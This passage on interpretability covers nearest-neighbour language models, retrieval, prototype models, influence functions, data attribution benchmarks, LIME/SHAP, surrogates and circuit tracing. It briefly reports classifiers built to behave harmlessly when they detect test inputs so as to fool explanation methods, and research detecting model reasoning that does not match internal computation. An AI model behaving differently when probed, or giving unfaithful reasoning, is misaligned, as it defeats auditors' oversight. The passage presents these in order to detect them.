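The closest relative of k-NN is the nearest-neighbour language model, which Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2019. The developer runs a trained network over a large body of text and, at every position, saves the embedding of the preceding words together with the word that came next. Each such pair is a case, and the next word is its label. For a new prompt, the program finds the k cases with the nearest embeddings. A neighbour at distance d gets a vote of e^(−d) for its word, and dividing by the total turns the votes into probabilities. The program then mixes these with the network's own prediction:

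p(word) = λ × p_neighbours(word) + (1 − λ) × p_network(word)

The developer sets λ somewhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose the prompt is "The bank refused because she had missed two", with k = 3 and λ = 0.25. The nearest stored passage is at a distance of 1, and its next word is "payments". The other two are both at a distance of 2, and their next words are "payments" and "instalments". The three passages' votes are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.135, respectively.

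| Next word | Neighbours | Network | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| payments | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| instalments | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| all others | 0 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

On its own, the network ranks "instalments" highest, but the three passages change the top word to "payments". A reviewer can repeat this calculation and run the deletion test. If she deletes the nearest passage, the fourth-nearest, also at a distance of 2, takes its place. If that passage continues with "instalments", that word leads again, by 0.47 to 0.31.

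The value of λ limits the passages' influence. At 0.25, they can't change any word's probability by more than 25 percentage points, and they can't displace the network's most probable word if it leads by more than about 33 points. As with the wrapper boxes, deleting a passage from the store doesn't remove what the network learned from it in training. Even with k = 3, a 200-word answer uses 600 retrieved passages, though many may be repeats.

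Developers more often put documents into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A search program picks a few documents that seem relevant to the question and pastes them in front of it. In Aamodt and Plaza's cycle, the search program retrieves the cases and the network reuses them, but the network doesn't take a vote among the cases that someone could recount. It may follow a document, combine it with what it learned in training, or ignore it. A user who sees three documents listed under an answer knows that the network received them, but not how much of the answer came from them.

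The deletion test still works if the program repeats the same random choices. However, if the answer stays the same after a document is deleted, it may come from the network's training or from another document with the same content. Editing the document can reveal more. If a reviewer changes "two missed payments" to "three" in a bank's lending policy and the answer changes to match, the answer depended on that line.

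### A language model with prototypes

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, adapted ProtoPNet's idea of learned prototypes to text. Their model, PRISM, works like an ordinary language model until it has an embedding, z, of the text so far. PRISM compares z with its prototypes and keeps the most similar ones. In the standard version of a small test model, it keeps 16 out of 1,024. It then writes z as a weighted sum of those prototypes plus a remainder r:

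z = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + a₁₆p₁₆ + r

An ordinary network would convert z directly into a score for every possible next word. PRISM applies the same conversion to each part of the sum, which shows how much each prototype adds to each word. After the words "can be fixed with a little" in a children's story, one prototype raised the score of "bit", another raised the scores of "help", "work" and "fix", and a third raised the scores of "love", "care" and "creativity".

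PRISM also displays training passages that lie close to each active prototype, but these passages are not part of the sum. ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with a real training example. Ley and colleagues left out this step because a stretch of text can usually continue in many ways, and a single training passage shows only one of them. A PRISM prototype is therefore the centre of a group of passages, and the displayed passages illustrate it.

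Since r is whatever the prototypes leave over, the parts always add up to the network's own answer. To find out how much the prototypes matter, Ley and colleagues removed each part in turn from a model trained on simple children's stories, and found that its predictions depended mostly on the prototypes. The intact model gave the correct next word a typical probability of about 29 per cent (a geometric mean, converted from the reported loss). This fell to 15 per cent without the remainder and to about 1 in 11,000 without the prototypes.

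But a prototype can contribute heavily to a prediction and still be useless as an explanation. Ley and colleagues also trained a version of the model without the two training terms that pull prototypes towards real passages. It predicted slightly better than the version with those terms and depended on its prototypes about as much. Yet for a sentence about a birthday cake, the prototype that contributed most favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child", whereas the top prototype in the version with the terms favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter".

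The largest PRISM model has 1.6 billion parameters. Across the sizes tested, PRISM models' average accuracy on standard tasks was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of comparable ordinary models. The work began during an internship at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models.

### Passages found because they resemble the answer

Guide Labs also built a larger model, Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) say that it can trace any group of generated words to words in the prompt, to human-readable concepts and to training data. The link to concepts is part of the model's calculation, because the word scores split exactly into contributions from the concepts and a remainder. For the link to training data, Madsen and colleagues describe a reviewer who diagnoses an output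 through its concepts or input words and then retrieves "similar training data".

A text's similarity to a model's answer is weaker evidence of influence than the text's use in calculating that answer. Suppose the searchable collection included a passage that the model never saw in training. A similarity search would rank the passage first if it resembled the answer closely enough, although it could not have influenced the model. A text that did influence the model might rank low because the model learned a style of reasoning from it but the answer uses quite different words.

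Some searches don't use the model. BM25, a formula from the 1990s, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It takes little compute, and a reviewer can use it to check whether an answer copies a known text. Researchers also use it as a baseline for methods that try to measure the effect of training examples.

### Influence functions

An influence function asks how a model's output would change if one training example counted slightly more during training. The model has a loss for each text, which is low when the model finds the text likely. For a training example z and an output q, the estimate is

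influence(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The gradient g(z) lists how quickly the loss on z rises as each parameter increases. The Hessian H describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the parameters move. Multiplying g(z) by the inverse of H gives the direction and relative size of the parameter shift if z counted more, and multiplying that by g(q) gives the shift's effect on q. If the result is positive, more weight on z would make q more likely.

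The calculation is easy to follow for a model with one parameter. Suppose a bank predicts how many days late a borrower will pay by averaging three past borrowers, who were 2, 4 and 9 days late, so the prediction is 5. A new borrower is 6 days late, and the loss, half the squared error, is 0.5. The gradients are 3, 1 and −4 for the past borrowers and −1 for the new one, and H is 1. Deleting a past borrower reduces that borrower's weight from one third to zero, so the estimated change in the loss is a third of the influence.

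| Past borrower | Influence | Estimated change in loss if deleted | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days late | −3 | −1.00 | −0.38 |
| 4 days late | −1 | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| 9 days late | 4 | +1.33 | +4.00 |

The estimate correctly identifies the third borrower as the helpful one but puts the effect of deleting that borrower at a third of its true size. It also makes the first borrower look three times as harmful as the second, although deleting either has the same effect. The formula is accurate only for small changes, and removing a third of the data is a large change.

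A single text among billions has a much smaller effect, but a large network introduces other errors. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the matrix H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to invert. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways around this problem. GradSim leaves H out, TrackStar estimates it from products of gradients, and K-FAC approximates it separately for each layer.

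The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train networks that far. Sindlinger and colleagues add that the effect of deleting one example can vary between training runs, so even a perfect estimate for one run may not hold for another.

Influence functions are also slow. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 training examples with them. At that rate, a million examples would take about 13 days. Ley and colleagues report that PRISM's prototypes make this kind of scoring about 500 times faster for the same amount of memory, though the faster estimates can still be wrong.

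### Checking the estimates

Nobody can retrain a large commercial model for every example, so researchers test influence methods on smaller models where they control the data. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained one model on all the text and another on the text without the sentences that contained the pattern. They kept the test items that only the first model got right, and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the pattern.

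For phrases such as "there are few cars", the best method was right up to 86 per cent of the time. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", it reached only 30 per cent, while BM25 found sentences with reflexives every time. For facts, such as which country's capital is Warsaw, the best results were 35 per cent with one collection of training text and 26 per cent with Wikipedia. These figures come from one training run per setting and rely on comparing each correct sentence with an incorrect version, which a reviewer of real outputs usually doesn't have.

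Many of the apparent mistakes were still related to the output. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but might help a model learn how to use them. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19 per cent mentioned both halves. Some of the sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

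These fragments may have had an effect, because a model can guess a city partly from how often its name appears. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed all the sentences they could find that mentioned both halves of a learned fact, and some that mentioned only one, accuracy on the facts with enough support in Wikipedia fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. Reviewers may be looking for a single sentence that taught the model a fact when no such sentence exists.

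Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They taught a model with 4 billion parameters that certain made-up functions return certain values, so only their own documents could be the source. When one document taught each fact, TRAK, a widely used method, recovered about 90 per cent of the right documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it recovered less than 10 per cent. EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the question cut TRAK's recovery rate to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout, partly because the functions had distinctive names.

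Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two features of the calculation. The first is that the methods average over all the words in a document, although only a few of them state the fact. The second is that the usual loss shrinks the gradient of any word the model already predicts well. If p is the probability of the correct word, then

usual gradient = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

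The gradient of the usual loss, −log p, contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the output. This factor is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a fact that the model has learned thoroughly almost disappears from the score. An alternative loss, the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), removes the factor. Yu and colleagues switched to this loss and counted only the ten highest-scoring words in each document. In one test, these changes raised the share of correct documents from 1 to 100 per cent. Averaged over all settings, the gains for six methods ranged from 35 to 72 percentage points.

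They then tested the new loss on an existing set of real facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining the model. At the largest number of removals, taking out the documents TRAK ranked highest now lowered accuracy by 40 per cent instead of 8. With both changes, the drop for EK-FAC grew from 30 to 46 per cent. This is better evidence than finding the right documents, because it measures how the model performs when retrained without them.

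Finding every document that states a fact is also a different task from measuring how much each document affected the model's output. If 50 documents state the same fact, deleting one leaves 49, so the deletion may have almost no effect. A method could therefore miss most of the 50 and still accurately estimate the effect of deleting any one of them.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested methods that estimate an example's effect by following the training run step by step instead of starting from the finished model. To get the true effect, they left the example out of one training step, replayed the rest of the run and measured the change in the loss. They found that existing formulas assume a simple training procedure, while most developers use AdamW, a more complicated one that carries information over from earlier steps. Matching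 the formula to AdamW improved the rank correlation between estimated and true effects.

| Model | Formula for the simple procedure | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 to 0.48 | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.67 |

Each range covers three learning rates, which set how far the parameters move at each step. The estimates were worst at the highest rate. These methods also need a record of the order in which the model was trained on its examples, which an outside reviewer is unlikely to have.

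The results also depend on the test. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjusted one copy of a model to make its own output more likely and another to make it less likely, then looked for the training texts whose loss differed most between the two. To compare methods, they trained the original model for one more step on each method's top texts and measured how much the probability of the output changed. With ten texts from Wikipedia, the average change was 78 per cent for their method and 57 per cent for BM25. TrackStar, the best of Sindlinger and colleagues' three methods on facts, averaged 8.9 per cent, barely more than the 8.8 per cent for random texts. The measure also counts changes that make the output less likely, and Berdoz and colleagues checked it by full retraining on only four outputs.

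### Whether the methods agree

Methods for tracing an output to training texts are imperfect, and they can also disagree about which texts influenced it. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven base models, scoring 1,000 documents in each combination. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model or shared words. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on embeddings.

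The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only when both methods used the same kind of information. For methods that used different kinds, it passed 65 per cent only when one used shared words and the other used embeddings.

Some gradient methods predicted influence-function scores well on this test, even though their rankings barely correlated with the influence-function rankings. Schoenegger and Roth take this as a sign that the methods assign similar relative importance to individual documents. But the test fits a separate predictor for each output, and that predictor can essentially only keep the first method's order or reverse it. The two methods could therefore have ranked documents in similar orders for some outputs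 and opposite orders for others.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could exploit the disagreement by choosing whichever method supports the claim they want to make. For example, a company that wanted to play down a source's role could try several methods and publish the results of the one that ranked it lowest.

### From a ranking to a short list

Even an accurate ranking of a million texts must be cut to five or ten before anyone can read it. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, found that taking the top-ranked texts and other common selection methods often did worse than picking texts at random.

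They measured how well a weighted average of the chosen examples' gradients could reproduce the gradient of the output. A good selection should reproduce it better than an empty list would. They chose lists of 1, 5, 10 and 25 examples from about 86,600 training examples and tested them on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

The top-ranked examples can fail this test in two ways. Some are outliers that rank high for almost every output, so they reveal little about any particular one. Others are near-duplicates, so the second adds almost nothing to the first.

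One way to deal with duplicates among the highest-ranked texts is to choose a shorter list with high coverage. Coverage is the sum, over all the highest-ranked texts, of each one's similarity to the nearest text on the list, where a text's similarity to itself is 1. Suppose the top four texts form two pairs, with the first and second about one subject and the third and fourth about another. The similarity is 0.9 within the first pair, 0.8 within the second and 0.1 between texts from different pairs. A list of the first and second texts has a coverage of 1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.2. A list of the first and third has a coverage of 1 + 0.9 + 1 + 0.8 = 3.7, so it represents the four much better.

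Schoenegger and Roth report that choosing from the top 100 examples by both coverage and influence made better use of a short list. Their score measures relevance to the model's gradients, and they did not test whether people understood the model better. Which examples are useful also depends on what the reviewer wants to know. Kowal and colleagues point out that scoring texts against a single answer tends to favour those that share its wording. A reviewer who wants to know why a model flatters its users might then get texts that repeat one compliment rather than the texts that taught it to flatter.

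### What a reviewer may conclude from an example

Imagine that a model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, and the screen shows an old forum post that recommends the same dose.

In a nearest-neighbour language model, the stored post directly affected the probability of the next word. The reviewer can calculate how much it added to the probability of the wrong number, then run the program again without it. This shows her what the network would have written without the stored post, but not what it would have written if it had never trained on that post.

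If a search program put the post in the prompt, the network received it but may not have used it. To check, she can change the dose in the post and ask again. If the answer changes to match, the post was a cause of the error, and removing it from the searchable collection may correct the next answer.

PRISM would show the post because it lies near a prototype that contributed to the answer. Deleting the post from the display would not change the answer. She could reduce the prototype's contribution and see whether the dose changes, but that would test the effect of the prototype, not the post.

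If a similarity search found the post after the model had answered, she knows only that a text with the same error exists. If records confirm that the post was in the training data, the model could have learned the dose from it or from any other text that repeats the mistake. The post is most useful as a starting point for finding those other texts.

A high influence score is a reason to investigate the post, but it isn't enough to blame the post's author. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that wrong scores could lead to unfair payments or undeserved blame. She should check whether a method based on different information also ranks the post highly. If she has the resources, she should retrain a model without the post and the other texts that recommend the dose, and compare it with models retrained without an equal number of random texts.

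## How case inspection compares with other ways of explaining models

Neighbours, prototypes and influential texts all explain a model by pointing to examples. Other methods describe the model's rule, the features that moved its output, or the processes inside it. They can be compared with case inspection by four questions:

- Does the method explain one output or the whole model?
- Is the explanation faithful by construction?
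- What can a person check or change with its help?
- What does it cost in accuracy or effort?

### Models that a person can read whole

A one-line rule fits all six stored loans: grant the loan if the applicant has missed at most two payments. A program can find this rule by trying every cut-off on every feature and keeping the one with the fewest errors. An auditor can read the rule in seconds and then know what the bank will decide for any applicant.

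The rule rejects S, who earns 61,000 and has missed three payments, while k-NN approves the loan. Nothing in the file shows which decision is better, because F matches S's income and C matches S's missed payments, but no stored borrower matches both. The auditor can predict the rejection from the rule, but to predict the approval she would have to work out that F and A outvote C.

But the rule doesn't show a reviewer which loans it rests on. The cut-off lies between two and three missed payments only because C missed three and defaulted. If C had in fact repaid, the one-line rule fitted to the corrected file would be "at most three", and the bank would lend to everyone with three missed payments. The same correction has a narrower effect in k-NN. R would get a loan, but the bank would still refuse an applicant who earns 36,000 and has missed three payments, because D and E would outvote C.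 A bad record can therefore affect more people through a rule than through k-NN.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe a general recipe for training readable models, in which the program looks for the model with the lowest total of

average error + price × complexity

A tree's complexity could be its number of leaves. Lending to everyone needs one leaf and gets three of the six loans wrong, so its total is 0.5 plus the penalty per leaf. The one-line rule needs two leaves and makes no errors, so its total is twice the penalty. The program chooses the rule as long as the penalty is below 0.5.

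For most tables of data, Rudin and colleagues prefer a model whose full calculation people can understand over one where they can understand only the individual predictions. By that standard, they would usually choose a short rule over k-NN with a large file of cases. For photographs, they recommend other designs, including networks that compare cases, such as ProtoPNet, which Chen helped invent.

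An additive model is less compact than a rule but can follow more complicated patterns. It has one curve for each feature and adds up the results:

score = constant + f(income) + g(missed payments)

The auditor can find out whether a higher income ever counts against anyone by checking whether the curve f falls anywhere. With k-NN, she had to run invented applications through the program and could still miss an exception. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, fits such curves by gradient boosting. It can also include a joint term for a pair of features, and if a pair includes income, she has to check that term too.

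### What readable models cost in accuracy

Rudin and colleagues argue that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. When data comes in tables with meaningful features, they say, most algorithms predict about equally well, and a readable model helps people find faults in the data. Their main example is COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that US courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS can require over 130 variables but seems no more accurate than a small decision tree that uses a couple of variables. They accept that extremely small models usually lose some accuracy.

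Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ranked k-NN and other readable models on 216 real datasets in *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, another version of *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They used R² for numerical outcomes and, for yes/no outcomes, the F1 score, which balances missed positives against false alarms. They then grouped the methods whose average ranks were statistically hard to tell apart.

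| Position | Numerical outcomes (137 datasets) | Yes/no outcomes (79 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | EBM | EBM |
| Middle | Additive neural network, symbolic regression, polynomial regression | k-NN, logistic regression, decision trees, additive neural network |
| Lowest | k-NN, linear models, decision trees | Naive Bayes |

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data, and naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class. The results on yes/no outcomes overlapped so much that Billa and colleagues advise trying several models on the data at hand.

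k-NN ranked better on datasets with many cases and worse on those with many features. It fell behind most other methods when a straight-line formula described the data well. But when no single feature closely tracked a numerical outcome, k-NN and decision trees beat the linear models. Billa and colleagues also tested the methods on data whose outcomes were distributed differently from those in training. k-NN rose in the ranking for numerical outcomes, but for yes/no outcomes it did markedly worse on datasets with few cases or many features.

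Ranks don't show how large the gaps are. In the tests by Howso's researchers, plain k-NN was less than three percentage points behind gradient boosting, which is not a readable model. Billa and colleagues also cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, in which opaque models came first on 14 of 20 datasets but only slightly outperformed the best readable models. A bank that wants yes/no decisions would therefore probably lose little accuracy by choosing k-NN over a small tree. An EBM might predict somewhat better, and the auditor could read its curves, but reviewers would lose the list of similar borrowers.

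Readable models also differ in how long they take to train. One method in the benchmark searches for the best possible small decision tree. Its trees were smaller than ordinary ones and about as accurate, but training took roughly a hundred times as long. k-NN was among the fastest to train.

### When the whole model is easier to explain than one decision

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) show in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that whether a single decision is easier to explain than a whole model depends on the model and on the kind of explanation. They studied how much computation different explanations need for models with yes/no features.

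Their main example extends the idea of a sufficient reason from one decision to a whole model. A set of features is sufficient for the whole model if the values of those features fix the result for every possible query. Missed payments alone are sufficient for the one-line loan rule, but not for k-NN on the loan file, because income decides the result there for applicants with three missed payments.

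In the earlier fraud check, a customer with no foreign address, no new account and no large transfer had two minimal sufficient reasons for passing. The check as a whole has only one minimal sufficient set, which contains all three features, because each feature decides the result for some customer.

Bassan and colleagues proved that every model has exactly one such minimal set, while the number of minimal reasons for a single decision can grow exponentially with the number of features. A program looking for the whole-model set can therefore drop features in any order and will always end up with the same set. This helps to explain the results for trees and neural networks:

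| Find the smallest sufficient set for | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| one decision | NP-complete | tractable | harder than NP-complete, under standard assumptions |
| the whole model | tractable | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

Checking any one set is quick for a tree, but a single decision may have a huge number of candidate sets. For a neural network, checking even one set is coNP-complete, and searching among the candidates makes the task even harder.

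Linear models show the opposite pattern. Suppose a bank awards 6, 6, 4, 4 and 1 points for five yes/no features and requires 10 points for a loan. The 1-point feature can change a decision only if some of the other features add up to exactly 9 points. Their points are all even, so they can't total 9, and the 1-point feature never matters. With 40 features and irregular points, answering the same question means searching for a combination with an exact total, and nobody knows a fast general method for that.

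The task is simple for one successful applicant. The program calculates how many points the applicant could lose on each feature. It then keeps features one at a time, starting with the largest possible loss, until the remaining features together could not reverse the decision.

The pattern differs again for other tasks. For a neural network, checking whether a feature appears in every sufficient reason for a single decision is tractable, but checking this for all queries is coNP-complete. Because the pattern varies by task, local checks are not always easier than global ones. Bassan and colleagues did not study k-NN, and the k-NN results of Barceló and colleagues concern single decisions, so neither paper shows whether local checks are easier for k-NN.

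These results measure a computer's work in the worst case, which is different from how hard a model is for a person to read. An auditor can see at once which features have the largest weights in a linear model, even if finding its smallest sufficient set would take too long. A sufficient set for the whole model also shows only which features can ever matter, not how they matter. It could still help an auditor confirm that a model never uses gender directly.

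### Scoring the features: LIME and SHAP

Many organisations already have a model that nobody can interpret and want explanations without replacing it. Feature attribution methods score how much each input feature contributed to one output. LIME and SHAP, two of the best known, can do this for almost any model by feeding it altered inputs and recording its outputs.

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It works in four steps:

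1. Create many altered versions of the query.
2. Ask the model for its output on each one.
3. Give more weight to the versions that are closest to the query.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to these outputs and report its weights.

A simplified version shows how this works for Q, who earns 40,000 and has missed two payments. We invent nine applicants, one for each combination of three incomes and one, two or three missed payments, and give them equal weight. We then run them through the k-NN program, count a loan as 1 and a refusal as 0, and fit a linear formula to the results.

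| Incomes of the invented applicants | Effect of 10,000 more income | Effect of one more missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000, 40,000, 45,000 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 20,000, 40,000, 60,000 | +0.08 | −0.33 |

The applicant, the program and the decision are the same in both rows, but income matters only in the second. The wider range includes someone with three missed payments and an income of 60,000, to whom the bank lends. LIME's user must choose the width of the neighbourhood, just as k-NN's user must choose k, and the choice can change the explanation. The scores can also vary from one run to the next, because LIME normally draws the altered versions at random.

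Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It uses the Shapley value, which earlier divided credit among stored cases, to divide credit among features. The program holds some features at the applicant's values, fills in the others from a set of comparison cases, and averages the model's outputs. If v stands for that average, then with two features

score for income = ½ × [v(income) − v(none) + v(both) − v(missed payments)]

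Here are the results for Q and S, with the six stored loans as the comparison cases:

| Features held at the applicant's values | Average for Q | Average for S |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Missed payments | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **SHAP score for income** | **0** | **0.50** |
| **SHAP score for missed payments** | **0.50** | **0** |

The two scores always add up to the difference between the applicant's result and the average result. For Q, SHAP attributes the whole difference to missed payments, which agrees with the earlier finding that an applicant with two missed payments gets the loan at any income.

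For S, missed payments get a score of zero, but S would lose the loan with one more missed payment. The score is zero because two effects cancel out. Holding missed payments at three lowers the average from 0.50 to 0.17 when income varies, but raises it from 0.67 to 1.00 when income stays at 61,000. A loan officer who told S that missed payments played no part would be misreading a correctly calculated score.

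The scores also depend on the comparison cases. If the bank compares Q only with the three borrowers who repaid, both of Q's scores are zero, because the program would lend to all of them too. The user should therefore always say whom the applicant is compared with. Exact calculation becomes slow with many features. Twenty features have more than a million combinations to hold fixed, so programs usually estimate the scores from a sample or use a shortcut for a particular type of model.

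LIME and SHAP can both create unrealistic inputs, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The model's answers for such inputs may be a poor guide to how it treats real people, and a developer could exploit this. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated against real people but behaved harmlessly whenever they detected an artificial input. LIME and SHAP often attributed the classifiers' decisions to harmless features.

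Madsen and colleagues hid words at random while training Steerling-8B, so that the model learned to handle missing words. A reviewer can then hide a word from the prompt without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

Feature attribution leaves the model's accuracy unchanged, and a user can test the scores by changing a feature and running the model again. But the scores don't help a reviewer find a bad record. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) points out that most explanation methods concentrate on a model's outputs and neglect the data and choices behind the model. If a clerk had entered C's outcome wrongly, SHAP would still correctly score each feature's contribution to decisions based on the mistake.

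### Fitting a readable model to imitate another

LIME fits a simple model around one query. A developer can also fit a readable model, called a surrogate model, to imitate the original across all queries. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) uses decision trees as surrogates and lets a user ask about incompletely described applicants, for example what income someone with three missed payments would need to get a loan. A list of neighbours can't answer that question, because the list is drawn up for one fully described applicant.

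The answers apply to the original model only if the tree imitates it well. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer. As a surrogate for k-NN, the one-line loan rule matches it on all six stored loans (100 per cent fidelity) but gives the wrong answer for S.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, none earning more than 100,000. Of these, 200 have missed at least three payments, and 40 of those 200 have missed exactly three and earn more than 50,000. The rule and k-NN disagree only on these 40, whom the rule refuses and k-NN accepts, so overall fidelity is 96 per cent. Fidelity is 80 per cent among the 200 people the rule refuses, and zero among the 40 who are like S. State and colleagues calculate fidelity for each leaf of the tree, which would reveal the 80 per cent but not the group on which the surrogate always disagrees with k-NN.

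A slightly larger tree would match k-NN on all 1,000 applications. It would lend to applicants with at most two missed payments, refuse those with more than three, and lend to those with exactly three if they earn more than 50,000. An auditor could therefore use it as an overview while reviewers continue to inspect the cases. With 60,000 loans and 20 features, a tree that closely matches k-NN might be too large to read.

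A surrogate can also rely on features that the original ignores. In the earlier example of northern and southern applicants, k-NN never used location, but southerners tended to have similar jobs and rents. A surrogate given location might refuse people for living in the south, because that would often reproduce k-NN's answer.

Rudin and colleagues say a real investigation went wrong in a similar way. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS in which race was an important variable, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race beyond race's link with age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues reject that inference because a variable can matter in an approximation without mattering in the original. They add that it is still unclear how COMPAS depends on race, which is hard for outsiders to establish while the formula is secret.

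### Looking inside a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internal calculations and how they produce its behaviour. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for *features*, patterns of internal activity that each represent something recognisable, such as a city or a line of computer code. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which approximates the network's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned list.

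By mid-2024, researchers were extracting such features from models with billions of parameters, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). The survey also covers problems with these lists, including duplicate features, features that never become active, and features that change when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start.

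To explain an output, researchers also need to know how the features affect one another. Circuit tracing, a method from the AI company Anthropic, addresses this:

1. Train a replacement for the parts of the network that are hard to read, built from features that are mostly inactive on any given input.
2. Run one prompt and record which features are active.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature pushes later features and the final output.
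4. Remove the weak links and label the features that remain.
5. Strengthen or suppress a feature in the original network and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In step 3, as *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes it, the strength of a link from feature s to a later feature or output t is

strength(s → t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

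If a "late payment" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 towards the word "refused", it adds 0.8 to that word's score. The 2026 paper builds graphs of such contributions for selected sentences of a model's written reasoning, to detect reasoning that doesn't match the model's internal calculation.

The resulting graph applies to one prompt, much as a list of neighbours applies to one query. *WASD* (2026), which looks for neurons sufficient to produce a behaviour, claims that the replacement model lets researchers analyse a model's overall behaviour from a small fraction of its neurons. This claim seems too strong, since the paper also says the graph describes how information flows for a specific prompt. The same feature can appear in many graphs, so researchers can gradually learn what it does, but they would need to study very many prompts to know its whole role.

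The graph is also less faithful than a k-NN program's list of voters. Barez and colleagues note that the replacement only approximates parts of the network and that the graph may capture only some of the mechanism. Madsen and colleagues warn that a feature can help reconstruct the network's internal numbers even if the network doesn't use it as a unit. Similarly, they note that a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a network, may show that information is present but not that the network uses it.

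Testing a feature in the original network gives stronger evidence, but *ADAG* (2026) notes that such tests take a lot of computation, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. It also cites a 2026 finding that circuits made of ordinary neurons are about as compact as those made of sparse autoencoder features. If this holds up, researchers may be able to use neurons and avoid the errors that a learned list of features introduces. Labelling the features takes a lot of human work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to automate it, but someone still has to check the labels.

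By studying a model's internals, researchers can examine and change behaviour that no list of similar cases would explain. Barez and colleagues survey methods for editing the knowledge stored in a model, removing a concept, and steering the model's output by changing its internal activity. Some researchers aim for a complete account of how a network works, but the survey lists incompleteness and scaling among the field's open problems. Barez and colleagues also warn that partial understanding can create false confidence.

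In Steerling-8B, by contrast, readable concepts are built into the network before training. Madsen and colleagues assembled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. Because the concepts contribute directly to the word scores, a user can strengthen or weaken one and see how the output changes. The parts added for the concepts make up 4 per cent of the model's parameters.

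Steerling-8B's average benchmark result was within about 10 per cent of the results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That difference in computation makes it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the concepts. In more controlled comparisons, Madsen and colleagues found a small drop in performance that didn't grow with the size of the training run. The company was testing its own product, so independent tests would make these results more convincing.

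The table compares the methods on the four questions.

| Method | One output or the whole model? | Faithful by construction? | What a person can check or change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN with its neighbours | One output | Yes, if the display shows all the voters and the voting rule | Recount the vote, and correct or delete cases | Middle or low rank among readable models; large files are slow to search |
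| Short rules, small trees, linear and additive models | Whole model | Yes | Foresee decisions and change the rule, but not see the cases behind it | Accuracy varies, with EBM ranked highest; some take long to train |
| LIME and SHAP | One output | No; scores depend on the neighbourhood or comparison cases | Change a feature and ask the model again | No loss of accuracy, but many queries to the model |
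| Surrogate model | Either | No; depends on fidelity | Read the surrogate and compare its answers with the original's | No loss of accuracy in the original; a close imitation may be too large to read |
| Circuit tracing | One output, though features recur across prompts | No; the replacement is an approximation | Strengthen or suppress features in the original network | Heavy computation and much labelling |
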